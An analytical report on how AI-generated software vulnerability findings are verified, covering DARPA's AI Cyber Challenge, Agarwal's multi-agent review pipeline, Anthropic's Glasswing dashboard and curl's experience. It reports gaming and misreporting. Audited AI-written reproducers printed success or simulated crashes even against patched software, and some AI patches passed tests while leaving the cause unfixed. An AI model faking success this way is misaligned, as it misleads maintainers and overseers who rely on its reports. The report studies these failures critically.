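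### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A safer approach is to plant new flaws. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. In the final, systems built by seven teams worked on real open-source projects for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand and inspired by old ones. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. No single system found all 54.

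To see how much the AI had contributed to the results, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later tried ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something crashes. Under laboratory conditions, fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, often where the input had to follow a complicated format. Some planted flaws were unusually easy to fix, such as back doors marked with the word "flag", so the totals may not carry over to natural flaws. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, 18 by DARPA's count and 25 by Zhang and colleagues' count.

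The penalty for wrong submissions was mild, although *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, describes its effect on the score as significant. A team whose submissions on a task were 90% correct lost almost none of its points for that task, one at 50% lost 6%, and one at 40% lost 13%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. The penalty still decided second place. Only 32% of the patches from the team Theori were correct, so it lost 16.3 points and finished 8.7 behind Trail of Bits. A maintainer who had to read those patches would probably want a steeper penalty.

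The organisers also sent the systems 13 scanner reports, five of them false. The two systems that relied on a language model's judgement and have published scores classified ten and nine of the reports correctly. The winning system, from Team Atlanta, accepted a report only if it could match the report to a crash the system had already produced, but it still matched two of the false reports to crashes. Evidence from running the code can therefore support a wrong conclusion if the validator links it to the wrong claim.

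A check can also reject an input that causes a real crash. One planted flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some of the teams' systems ran the input only once, detected no crash and discarded a correct finding.

Patches were harder to verify than crashes. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler repair agents that used models from the time of the competition, then examined the patches that had passed every automatic test. Experts judged 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some of the wrong patches stopped an endless loop with an arbitrary limit without fixing its cause, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

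## Verification pipelines tried on real software

In controlled tests, researchers know which findings are correct or can determine this afterwards. A pipeline used on real software has no list of correct answers to check against, and most of the findings it receives may be false. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) gives an early measure of the problem. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, had found a use-after-free by hand in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, and tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find it too. Heelan gave o3 the relevant 3,300 lines of code 100 times, without tools or any way to run code. By Heelan's count, o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, found nothing in 66 and made 28 false reports (the figures add up to 102).

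Only 8 of the 36 reports (22%) were correct, and the other 78% were false. Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote* gives the experiment's false-positive rate as about 28%, but that is the share of runs that produced a false report.

Given 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But another run reported a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, which became CVE-2025-37899. Heelan estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

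Heelan told a sceptical reader that it doesn't matter if 99% of a model's output is nonsense as long as something can verify it. That is true only if the verifier almost never accepts a false report. If there are fifty false reports for every real one, a validator that accepts 90% of the real reports and 10% of the false ones raises precision to only 15%. To reach 90% precision while still accepting 90% of the real reports, it could accept no more than one in 500 false reports. Validators that only read code are unlikely to be that accurate, so most pipelines also run the software.

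### The execution check

The check begins with building the reported version of the software in a clean environment. This removes reports about code that no build contains, such as the supposed interaction between two Vim functions written for different operating systems. The build can also fail for reasons unrelated to the flaw. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Bo Chen (2026) tried to run the published code of 18 papers on AI-driven vulnerability work. Ten worked as supplied, one worked after Chen installed missing packages, and seven never finished.

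The next step is to run the reproducer. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes a server that copies the agent's input into a fresh container with no network access and limits on memory and time, then runs it. The server reports back only whether the input triggered an error and how many distinct crashes the agent has caused so far. Running the input removes flaws that exist only in the agent's reasoning. It also makes cheating harder, because the run takes place outside the agent's workspace and uses the real program instead of the agent's own copy.

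Testers build the program with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer, which reports the type of error and the chain of function calls that led to it. This report can show that a crash is real but its claimed cause is wrong. *Veritas* (2026), a system for finding flaws in compiled programs, checks that the crash location and call chain match the claimed flaw. *Revelio* (2026), which looks for memory errors in large projects, confirms a flaw only if the detector reports it again on an independent rerun. The report also helps remove duplicates, since crashes with the same error type and the same last few function calls usually come from one bug.

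The fourth step is to run the same input on a fixed version, where the crash should disappear. Chen's audit of 102 AI-made reproducers for known vulnerabilities shows why this step is needed. Many of the reproducers printed a success message or crashed as intended. Chen reached a verdict on 30 of them by running them against patched software, and 20 still signalled success. One, whose code contained the comment "simulate vulnerability", was supposed to demonstrate an OpenSSL flaw but crashed the program by calling an OpenSSL function directly with a null pointer, which can crash any version.

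Chen also ran 19 of the reproducers with harmless input, and seven still signalled success. Only two cases had passed every test when Chen published the results. The audit covers a single collection, and the figure of 20 may be somewhat too high because some of the supposedly patched systems took their packages from discontinued sources that had no fix. Even so, an agent-written success message is poor evidence by itself.

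A newly discovered flaw usually has no fixed version, so someone must write a patch before this step is possible. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in Node.js packages, warns that a patch may block the tested reproducer but leave other variants open. Heelan nearly made this mistake with the first ksmbd flaw. The proposed fix freed the memory and then cleared a pointer to it, but o3's report on the second flaw showed that another connection could use the memory between those two steps. The original reproducer might well have stopped working even with this inadequate fix.

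Last, the testers confirm that an attacker could reach the code. *Revelio* notes that misusing an internal function can cause a crash that nobody could exploit. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) accepts a crash only if the reproducer works under default settings. This step removes real bugs that pose no threat, but it depends heavily on judgement. The flawed code may be in a library that hundreds of programs use, and someone has to work out which of those programs to test.

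### Flaws that do not crash

The execution check works best on memory errors. The 9 June security advisory from OpenSSL (2026) lists many flaws that are not memory errors. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported seven of these, some of which other people also found. One lets an attacker forge a message with no encrypted content by giving it an all-zero authentication tag. Another came from a typo that put the wrong certificate into a chain, so a program could accept an attacker's certificate as its root of trust. In both cases the program keeps running normally, and a memory-error detector would not detect the flaw.

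To check such a flaw, someone has to write a test of what the program should do, such as reject a certain message. That test can be wrong. One of Agarwal's reproducers seemed to confirm that wolfSSL, an encryption library, leaked secret data, but it was detecting the result of its own calculation. For permissions flaws, whoever writes the test must also know who is supposed to have access, and the project may never have written that down.

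Common rules for counting crashes exclude other real flaws. Agarwal found that a remote attacker could flood an OpenSSL server with packets until it ran out of memory, and OpenSSL rated this flaw, CVE-2026-34183, as Moderate. The server in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* would not count a run that ended only because the system killed the program, and the Windows benchmark excludes resource exhaustion altogether. Flaws that depend on timing are also easy to miss. The one o3 found in ksmbd depends on precise timing between two connections, so a valid reproducer could fail on most runs.

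### How Refute-or-Promote works

Agarwal's pipeline has agents argue about each candidate finding before and after testing it. Agarwal ran it alone for 31 days, alongside a full-time job, on targets that included security libraries, compilers and the text of the C++ standard. The model subscription cost about $250, not counting Agarwal's time.

The agents start from the latest stable release, because maintainers often reject findings about unreleased code. Three or more agents then search in parallel, each with a different part of the code and different background material, such as a list of the project's past flaws. For each candidate flaw, the agent must explain why it might not be exploitable.

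In stage A, one agent argues that the candidate is a vulnerability and two others try to disprove it. The opponents see the claim but not the first agent's reasoning, so a persuasive argument can't sway them. A candidate survives if neither opponent can refute it from the code and the first agent has a plausible attack. This stage rejected about 63% of the candidates.

Stage B has two advocates and three opponents, and gives them different amounts of information. One opponent reads a full summary of the case, another reads only the claim, and the third, a stronger model, reads a partial summary. Agarwal gives more weight to disagreement from a reviewer without prior context than to agreement among reviewers that have read the same material. Stage B rejected about 42% of the candidates that reached it.

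In Stage C, agents run the reproducer, on a rented cloud machine if necessary, and no finding goes to a maintainer unless this test succeeds. Other agents challenge the severity rating, and they lowered it in 8 of the 9 cases that Agarwal measured.

In stage D, a model from another family receives a short summary and a few places to start reading, then criticises the finding independently. This is meant to catch errors that models from the same family share. Stage D rejected about five candidates that had survived the earlier stages. When Agarwal examined libfuse, a library for building file systems, OpenAI's Codex found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved, and it found three bugs that the agents had missed. The numbers are small, but a critic from another family seems worth having.

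### What the pipeline achieved

The pipeline rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security candidates, or 79%. Agarwal calculated this figure afterwards by mapping several campaigns, which had been run differently, onto the four stages. The procedure had settled by the time it was used on wolfSSL and Little CMS, a colour-management library, so the figure for those two is cleaner. The pipeline rejected 25 of their 30 candidates, or 83%. Neither percentage measures accuracy, since a pipeline that rejected every candidate would score 100%.

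Acceptance by outsiders is better evidence. Agarwal's work led to four CVEs, two in libfuse and one each in Little CMS and OpenSSL. Maintainers also merged eight security-related fixes that have no CVE, although the status of two is disputed. Outside security, the C++ committee accepted one defect report and its editors merged five corrections. Agarwal also reported three compiler bugs.

Agarwal counts more than 36 outcomes in total, including the C++ work, so this is a different group from the roughly 36 security candidates that survived. The four CVEs and eight merged fixes amount to about a third of those candidates. Some of the others were still awaiting a decision, so the precision of the pipeline's accepted findings is unknown.

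It is also unclear which parts of the pipeline helped. Agarwal never ran an ablation, which compares results with each stage removed in turn. The method changed throughout, as Agarwal turned failures into rules, 56 of them from OpenSSL alone. Agarwal alone decided which stage deserved credit for each rejection, and the resulting figures are slightly inconsistent. The rates for stages A and B leave about 37 candidates, so stages C and D together should have removed only one or so, yet stage D alone removed about five. Agarwal notes that merging several waves of candidates distorts the counts, which may explain the mismatch.

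Agarwal's comparison of results before and after the pipeline is also weak. In the first OpenSSL campaign, more than 80 agents produced no CVEs, while about 15 agents using an early form of the pipeline produced two in libfuse. But libfuse may have been an easier target. Agarwal credits the OpenSSL CVE to a second campaign that began on 29 March with the improved method. According to OpenSSL's advisory, however, Agarwal reported that flaw on 18 March. Either one of the dates is wrong or the finding came from earlier work.

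Finally, the results depended on an expert operator. Agarwal writes that the agents discovered no vulnerability autonomously, and nobody has independently repeated the campaign.

### An OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

Agarwal made the test mandatory after a mistake in the first OpenSSL campaign. The agents had reported a padding oracle in OpenSSL's code for CMS, a format for encrypted and signed messages. Padding is filler that follows a set pattern inside the encrypted data. If a program responds differently to valid and invalid padding, an attacker can send it many altered messages and gradually work out the secret from its responses. This kind of attack is named after Daniel Bleichenbacher, who published it in 1998.

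Ten agents, including a stronger model that acted as arbiter, reviewed the claim. They unanimously confirmed it and rated its severity at 5.9 out of 10.

When the padding is valid, OpenSSL extracts a key and uses it to decrypt the rest of the message. All ten reviewers wrongly assumed that this key would be correct, so decryption would succeed and the attacker would notice. That holds for the original message, but an altered message that happens to have valid padding yields a wrong key. This key fails the next integrity check, and the attacker sees the same result as with invalid padding.

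Another agent, with a fresh context, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, which refuted the claim. More reviewers of the same kind would probably not have helped, because their errors were correlated.

The test refuted that claim but did not show that the CMS code had no padding oracle. On 16 April, Gaynor reported a real one, a Bleichenbacher oracle now tracked as CVE-2026-42768. One form of the attack is possible when an application decrypts a message without specifying the recipient's certificate. Another is possible when the specified recipient isn't in the message and the attacker can see both the error code and the decrypted output. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low because it knows of no application that gives a remote attacker either opportunity. Its advisory does not link the flaw to the claim Agarwal's agents made, and the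 two may have little in common.

### A real flaw that every reviewer rejected

The opposite mistake involved Little CMS, which PDF viewers and Java use to handle colour. One of its functions calculates the size of a table in a colour profile by multiplying several numbers. If the product is too large for the space provided, it wraps round to a smaller number, and the function checked for this only after multiplying. The library could then reserve too little memory and later read past the end of it.

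The reviewing agents unanimously rejected the finding, with the verdict "DO NOT FILE". The smallest file they knew of that would trigger the flaw was 174 megabytes, and they saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver it. Agarwal overruled them and assigned another agent to look for a smaller file, and it found one of 4.8 kilobytes. The reviewers had wrongly assumed that the smallest file they knew of was the smallest possible.

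Agarwal (2026), in *A 992-Byte PDF That Crashes Poppler*, reports that a tiny PDF crashed several viewers and thumbnail generators that use the Poppler library on a standard Ubuntu system. A file manager can call one of these generators when someone merely opens a folder. Ghostscript and ImageMagick blocked the attack. LibreOffice crashed on one machine but rejected the file on another. A reviewer who tested only Ghostscript and ImageMagick, however carefully, could have wrongly concluded that attackers couldn't reach the flaw.

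The finding was correct for every released version that contained the code, but the maintainer already knew about the bug. The maintainer had fixed it in the development code in February and March, crediting two outside reporters, but had not released the fix or described it as a security matter. Agarwal filed a private report on 13 April, and the maintainer closed it four days later without engaging with it. Agarwal published the details that day, and MITRE assigned CVE-2026-41254.

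In an update in *lcms2 <= 2.18 CubeSize() integer overflow*, Agarwal (2026) reports that a release with the fix followed on 24 April and that the US National Vulnerability Database raised the flaw's severity from 4.0 to 7.5. Agents that lower severity ratings may often be correcting an exaggeration, but this case is a reason not to assume that the lower rating is right.

Agarwal recovered this finding by hand but did not measure recall, so we don't know how many other real flaws the pipeline discarded. Rechecking a random sample of the roughly 135 rejected candidates would give an estimate.

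### Confirming reports by exploiting them

Many flaws that never crash a program still leave evidence when an attack succeeds. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents that tries to confirm a reported flaw by attacking an isolated copy of the software. They tested it on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. AXE received the source code, a running copy of the application, the type of weakness and the suspected lines of code. Separate automated tests then checked whether an attack had worked, for instance by looking for unauthorised changes to a database.

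| System | Report details and source code | Confirmed in one run | Confirmed in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXE | Yes | 25% | 30% |
| Single agent | Yes | 15% | 17.5% |
| AXE, restricted | No | 7.5% | 10% |
| T-Agent | No | 7.5% | 10% |
| AutoGPT | No | 2.5% | 10% |

Access to the report details and source code made the largest difference, raising AXE's success rate from 10% to 30%. Dividing the work among several agents seems to have helped too, but the gap between AXE and the single agent is small (12 flaws to 7) and could partly be luck. A conventional web scanner found none of the 40 flaws.

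Every report in the test was true, so the test measured AXE's sensitivity, the share of real reports it confirms, but did not measure how often it would confirm a false one. With a sensitivity of 30%, a failed attempt is weak evidence against a report. If half the reports in a batch are real and AXE never confirms a false one, a report it fails to confirm still has a 41% chance of being real. Sajadi and colleagues therefore recommend that people keep reviewing unconfirmed reports. In 15 of the 25 failures they examined, the agents had misunderstood what the vulnerability allowed.

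AXE ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model would probably confirm more flaws. But the researchers had located each flaw using patches, advisories and public exploits, and many real reports give less precise locations.

A successful attack is strong evidence, but the agent can still describe it incorrectly. Sajadi and colleagues followed AXE's written instructions for its 12 successful attacks in a fresh environment and reproduced 11. The remaining attack had also worked, but AXE's report included steps that did not match the attack.

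Outside the main test, the researchers gave AXE some imprecise alerts from the scanner Semgrep. AXE confirmed one known vulnerability from several alerts that pointed to the same problem. From another alert, it produced a working attack on a flaw that had no public advisory but that the developers had already fixed in the latest version.

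## What the developers of the agents report

Companies that build agents run pipelines like Agarwal's on hundreds of projects, and some publish the results. These are the largest records of AI findings on real software, although each company is reporting on its own product. Anthropic's record is unusually detailed because it includes both the number of candidate findings its models produced and the number that turned out to be real.

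Anthropic published less in February 2026, when it announced that it had found more than 500 vulnerabilities but listed only three. In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, a message to a security mailing list, Malcolm (2026) noted that the three did not appear to have CVEs and asked about the rest.

In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives outside organisations access to Claude Mythos to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and in May it opened a public dashboard for that work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software do not appear on the dashboard.

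### From candidates to patches

The dashboard's counts for 2 November 2026 run as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

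EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), published on 30 November, still gives the same totals for reports and patches.

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced. Anthropic sends some candidates to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the problem, judges whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes the report for the maintainer. The firms have judged 6,009 findings valid, but only 1,862 have reached maintainers this way. Some of the others are duplicates, and Anthropic is holding back many more because it lacks the capacity to report them.

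The 3,225 unreviewed reports make up 63% of the total, and the dashboard carries a warning that they may contain false positives. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that maintainers had asked for these direct reports, but the November dashboard lists such requests as only one of the reasons for sending them.

Anthropic's models are producing candidates much faster than the firms can review them. Between 26 August and 2 November, the models produced 11,813 new candidates, while the number of reviewed findings rose by 1,368, or about 20 a day. At that rate, the firms would need more than four years to review the 31,590 candidates still waiting, even if no more arrived.

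Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a service that lets a project's maintainers receive the model's reports as soon as a scan ends, before any person has reviewed them. The service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers learn of real flaws sooner, but they have to check the reports themselves.

Only 12% of the 5,087 reported findings have a patch. This is weak evidence that the rest are false, because many of the reports were recent. The ledger listed about 2,300 reported findings in late August, so maintainers probably received more than half of the total in the ten weeks before the count. Some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

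Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact than its true-positive rate, but maintainers also patch bugs that are not vulnerabilities. The dashboard counts a finding as patched if a fix landed after the report, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. When maintainers publish no advisory, Anthropic uses Claude to look for the fix, so part of the patch count also relies on AI findings.

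### What the 94.2% covers

The true-positive rate is the 6,009 findings judged valid divided by the 6,376 reviewed, including the duplicates and "won't fix" bugs mentioned earlier. The firms decide what is valid, and a maintainer's later rejection does not automatically lower the rate. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may sometimes accept an invalid finding or reject a valid one.

The rate is weak evidence about the 83% of candidates that nobody has reviewed. Depending on how many of those are real, between 16% and 99% of all 37,966 candidates are valid. How close the true figure is to the rate among reviewed candidates depends on how Anthropic chose which ones to review. It puts severe candidates first, and these may be easier to confirm than minor ones, for instance because they come with a crash.

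The firms could narrow this range by checking a random sample of 300 candidates from the backlog. At 20 reviews a day, this would take about two weeks and give the share of valid candidates to within about six percentage points.

The 45 unreviewed findings that curl received are a small hint of what such a sample might show. Stenberg writes that Anthropic's own analysis rated 44 of them low, the kind the firms seldom see. Curl accepted five as vulnerabilities and judged 36 more to be ordinary bugs. If both groups count as true positives, which is roughly Anthropic's definition, the true-positive rate is 91%. The unreviewed candidates may therefore contain few outright errors but also few vulnerabilities, although one batch from one carefully maintained project can't settle this.

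The rate has also risen, and new reviews alone can't explain the increase. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives 4,576 valid findings out of 5,008 reviewed on 26 August, or 91.4%. By 2 November, the number reviewed had risen by 1,368 and the number valid by 1,433, so the number rejected had fallen from 432 to 367. At least 65 earlier rejections must have become valid or dropped out of the count. These changes account for only about one percentage point, but they mean that the rise to 94.2% is not purely due to better findings.

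In May Anthropic concluded that it was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. Claude had rated 6,202 candidate vulnerabilities as high or critical, and reviewers had checked 1,752 (28%) of them. They judged 90.6% of those they checked to be valid and 62.4% to be both valid and high or critical. Anthropic then applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202. This is more defensible than applying the overall rate to every candidate, because it compares severe candidates with other severe candidates. But it assumes that the candidates already checked were typical, which is doubtful if reviewers began with the most convincing ones.

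### Fingerprints of unpublished findings

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unfixed flaw without helping attackers. It keeps a public ledger of hash commitments so that outsiders can check later that it has not changed its account. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint. Anyone who has the document can recompute the fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from the fingerprint or write a different document with the same fingerprint.

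According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company prepares a file in a fixed format for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The file lists the project, the version and location of the code, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm, and a separate fingerprint of the proof of concept. Anthropic computes the file's fingerprint with a standard function, SHA-3-512, and at first publishes only this fingerprint. It publishes the file once the disclosure window closes, and anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the one published earlier.

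If Anthropic had since changed a flaw's severity rating from medium to high, or changed the line where it reported the flaw, the fingerprints would not match. The company can revise a rating openly, and the ledger then shows the new rating beside the original. It also promises never to remove a fingerprint, so it can't quietly drop its failures from the ledger as long as somebody keeps old copies.

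A matching fingerprint proves that the file is unchanged, but not that the finding is correct. A false report has a fingerprint too.

The fingerprint is also weak evidence of when Anthropic found the flaw. The commitment date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the fingerprint appeared. Outsiders can rely only on the date they first saw the fingerprint, and according to Garrity, Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, by early September. If another researcher publishes the same flaw after Anthropic discovers it but before the next update, the fingerprint can't show who was first.

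Outsiders also can't tell from the commitments what Anthropic left out. Anthropic chooses which findings to enter in the ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November, less than a fifth of the number of candidates. If it withdraws an entry before revealing the details, outsiders see the fingerprint and a date but can't tell whether the finding was wrong.

### VulnCheck's reviews

Garrity has compared the ledger with the dashboard several times for VulnCheck, a vulnerability-data company. The table combines figures from those reviews and from Anthropic. The ledger's count of fixed findings in the first column is from 9 June, but it had not changed since May.

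| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| True-positive rate | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn from the ledger | | 245 | 419 |
| Marked duplicate in the ledger | | 2 | 1,654 |

The first review, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026), appeared on 9 June. It noted that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE Anthropic had named when it launched Glasswing. Ten findings had also passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic publishing them, and another 168 would reach it within a month.

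Anthropic has since added the missing CVE, which covers a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, acknowledges that some high and critical findings are overdue. The company is giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days and will then publish the reports. The shorter deadlines that begin in January will not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, so outsiders may wait longer for details of these findings, which they have the most reason to check.

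On 8 September Garrity questioned the true-positive rate because Anthropic had withdrawn more ledger entries (245) than it had marked as fixed (202). Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding, when the finding repeats a known issue, or when an edit gives the file a new fingerprint. The total doesn't separate these reasons, so it can't serve as a count of false positives.

Garrity also found that the totals did not match. The dashboard counted 421 patched findings and the ledger 202, while Anthropic's separate list of CVEs had 70 entries and the ledger mentioned 82. The two patch counts measure different things. Cornelißen reads the dashboard as counting every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, and the ledger as marking only some of these as fixed. The waiting period between a patch and full publication, then 45 days, could explain part of the gap. The mismatch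 in CVEs looks more like poor bookkeeping.

The difference matters for the harshest claim in the third review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which appeared on 9 November. It reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months and only 15 fixes. The 15 fixes are the increase in the ledger's count. The dashboard's count of patched findings rose by 208, which is still small beside 12,000 but about fourteen times the ledger's increase.

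Anthropic's ledger counts a finding as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The 1,654 duplicates are therefore not evidence that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them, though the same review treats the jump in duplicates as proof of this. Outsiders do rediscover flaws, and Anthropic gives the rising rate of rediscovery as a reason for the shorter deadlines.

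Anthropic said on 8 October that it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). On 2 November it lowered the figure to 3,225 because it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The drop of roughly 1,700 is close to the number of duplicates in the ledger. If the removed reports are mostly those duplicates, about a third of the unverified reports repeated another report from Anthropic. The correction makes the totals more accurate, but maintainers had already received the reports.

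VulnCheck counts 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, while Anthropic's figures include 230 CVE records. Garrity includes credits from advisories and Linux kernel commits in addition to the ledger, so Anthropic's record may understate its successes as well as its failures.

### Who agrees with Claude about severity

Anthropic and the maintainers disagree most clearly about severity. In Garrity's September comparison, Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The comparison used only findings that both had rated. Maintainers usually give a rating by publishing an advisory, which they are unlikely to do for an ordinary bug, so the share of all reports that they consider serious is probably lower than 51.3%.

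The outside firms agree with Claude far more often. In Anthropic's published comparison of 1,868 findings that the firms reviewed, the two ratings match exactly for 88%. Claude rated 1,430 of these findings critical or high, and the firms kept 1,373 (96%) in one of those two bands. But they agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings.

That 96% is hard to reconcile with the figures from May, when only 69% of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical and that reviewers judged valid kept a high or critical rating. Claude's ratings may have improved, but the newer comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The company gives priority to severe findings, so one that a firm downgraded to low is less likely to be there. Agreement could also be higher if the firms see Claude's rating before they give their own.

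Anthropic attributes the maintainers' lower ratings to projects having their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a finding. Garrity would like to see the calculation behind each rating. The ledger omits the CVSS metrics, the standard set of answers about how an attack works that determine its severity score. They would show whether Claude tends to assume, for example, that an attacker needs no password. For now, recipients of these reports have good reason to treat Claude's severity ratings as provisional, even when a security firm has endorsed them.

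### Other developers' records

An advantage of the Firefox record is that Mozilla, which maintains the software, decided which findings were real. Mozilla identified 22 vulnerabilities from Anthropic's 112 Claude Opus 4.6 reports, so about one report in five described a security flaw. Mozilla later tested Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Anthropic's account of this work does not include the number of reports Mozilla rejected, so the precision of the two models can't be compared.

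The count of 271 also depends on what qualifies as a vulnerability. Anthropic calls them vulnerabilities, while HeroDevs' *EOL Software*, a vendor's article, describes most of them as lower-severity hardening findings, meaning changes that make an attack harder without closing a known route. The increase from 22 to 271 is good evidence that the newer effort found more to fix, but weaker evidence of a difference between the models, since the two searches may have differed in length and scope.

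Other Glasswing partners have released less. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they considered high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's engineers know their own systems, so their judgement is useful evidence, but Anthropic's account gives no rate for either the model or the humans. For Microsoft, Anthropic reports only that the company expects its number of new patches to keep growing, which doesn't show how many false reports engineers had to read to produce them.

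Google's agent Big Sleep is known mainly for individual successes. HeroDevs credits it with finding a memory error in the database engine SQLite in October 2024 and with catching another flaw, by July 2025, before attackers could exploit it. These cases show that the agent can find important flaws, but without the total number of reports it made, we can't tell how often it is wrong.

The best outside evidence on OpenAI's Codex Security, formerly called Aardvark, comes from curl. Stenberg wrote in May that Codex Security and two other AI tools, AISLE's and ZeroPath's, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the findings became CVEs. The maintainers, who have no product to sell, confirmed these results themselves. Their figures imply that roughly one fix in twenty was for a vulnerability. But the figures combine three tools and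 leave out reports that led to no fix, so readers can't use them to rank the tools or estimate their precision.

AISLE's own account of its work on curl has the same gap. It lists 24 code changes and five CVEs, which it counts as 29 valid findings, without saying how many others curl rejected. On OpenSSL, AISLE's tool found twelve previously unknown flaws. *curl bug bounty shutdown and the open source incidents*, a second-hand account by the software company SoftwareSeni, claims that no invalid report reached the OpenSSL maintainers and credits the experts who checked the findings first. Even if this is true, twelve correct reports out of twelve are compatible with an error rate of up to 22%, by the calculation used earlier for random samples. The account also omits how many candidates the experts discarded, so the result is evidence about the tool and the experts together.

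Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning service, KIberschutz, and does publish its total, 120 findings reported in 15 projects. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. Cornelißen attributes the difference to checking every finding and attaching reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. That is plausible, and the number of reports per project doesn't explain the gap, since both average seven or eight. But many of Anthropic's reports were still recent when it counted the patches, and Cornelißen has a service to promote. Comparing Anthropic's reviewed and unreviewed reports would be a better test of checking, because the same company sends both, but its dashboard gives only a combined patch count.

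## What maintainers report on the receiving end

A security firm that checks a finding for Anthropic only has to determine whether the problem is real and how severe it is. The maintainers then have to decide whether to change their software. Curl's decisions are unusually well documented because Stenberg writes about them almost every week and wants to publish every report, including the wrong ones, once the team has dealt with it.

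### Curl with and without a bug bounty

The curl project offered a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a vulnerability, until the end of January 2026. In 2025 it received more than twice as many reports as in earlier years. Many were what Stenberg calls AI slop, reports of problems that did not exist. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project explained that paying for reports had encouraged people to invent problems "in bad faith".

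When the payments stopped, curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports and bounties, to the code-hosting site GitHub. It then received considerably fewer reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, suggested that the new platform might be part of the reason, or that people sending slop might not have found it yet. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. One reason was that GitHub gave the team no way to publish invalid reports or label them as slop.

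Reports then came in faster than ever, but they were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by late April the volume was about double the 2025 rate. Curl was confirming 15–16% of the reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before AI reports became common. More of the rest described ordinary bugs. Almost every report still showed signs of AI use.

The pace of reports kept rising. On 14 May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg's weekly email *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*.

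### The same change at other projects

Willy Tarreau, a developer who follows the Linux kernel's security list, said it received two or three reports a week about two years ago, perhaps ten a week over the past year, and five to ten a day since the start of 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He blamed the first increase entirely on AI slop. Most of the newer reports were correct, and there were so many that the team had to bring in more maintainers.

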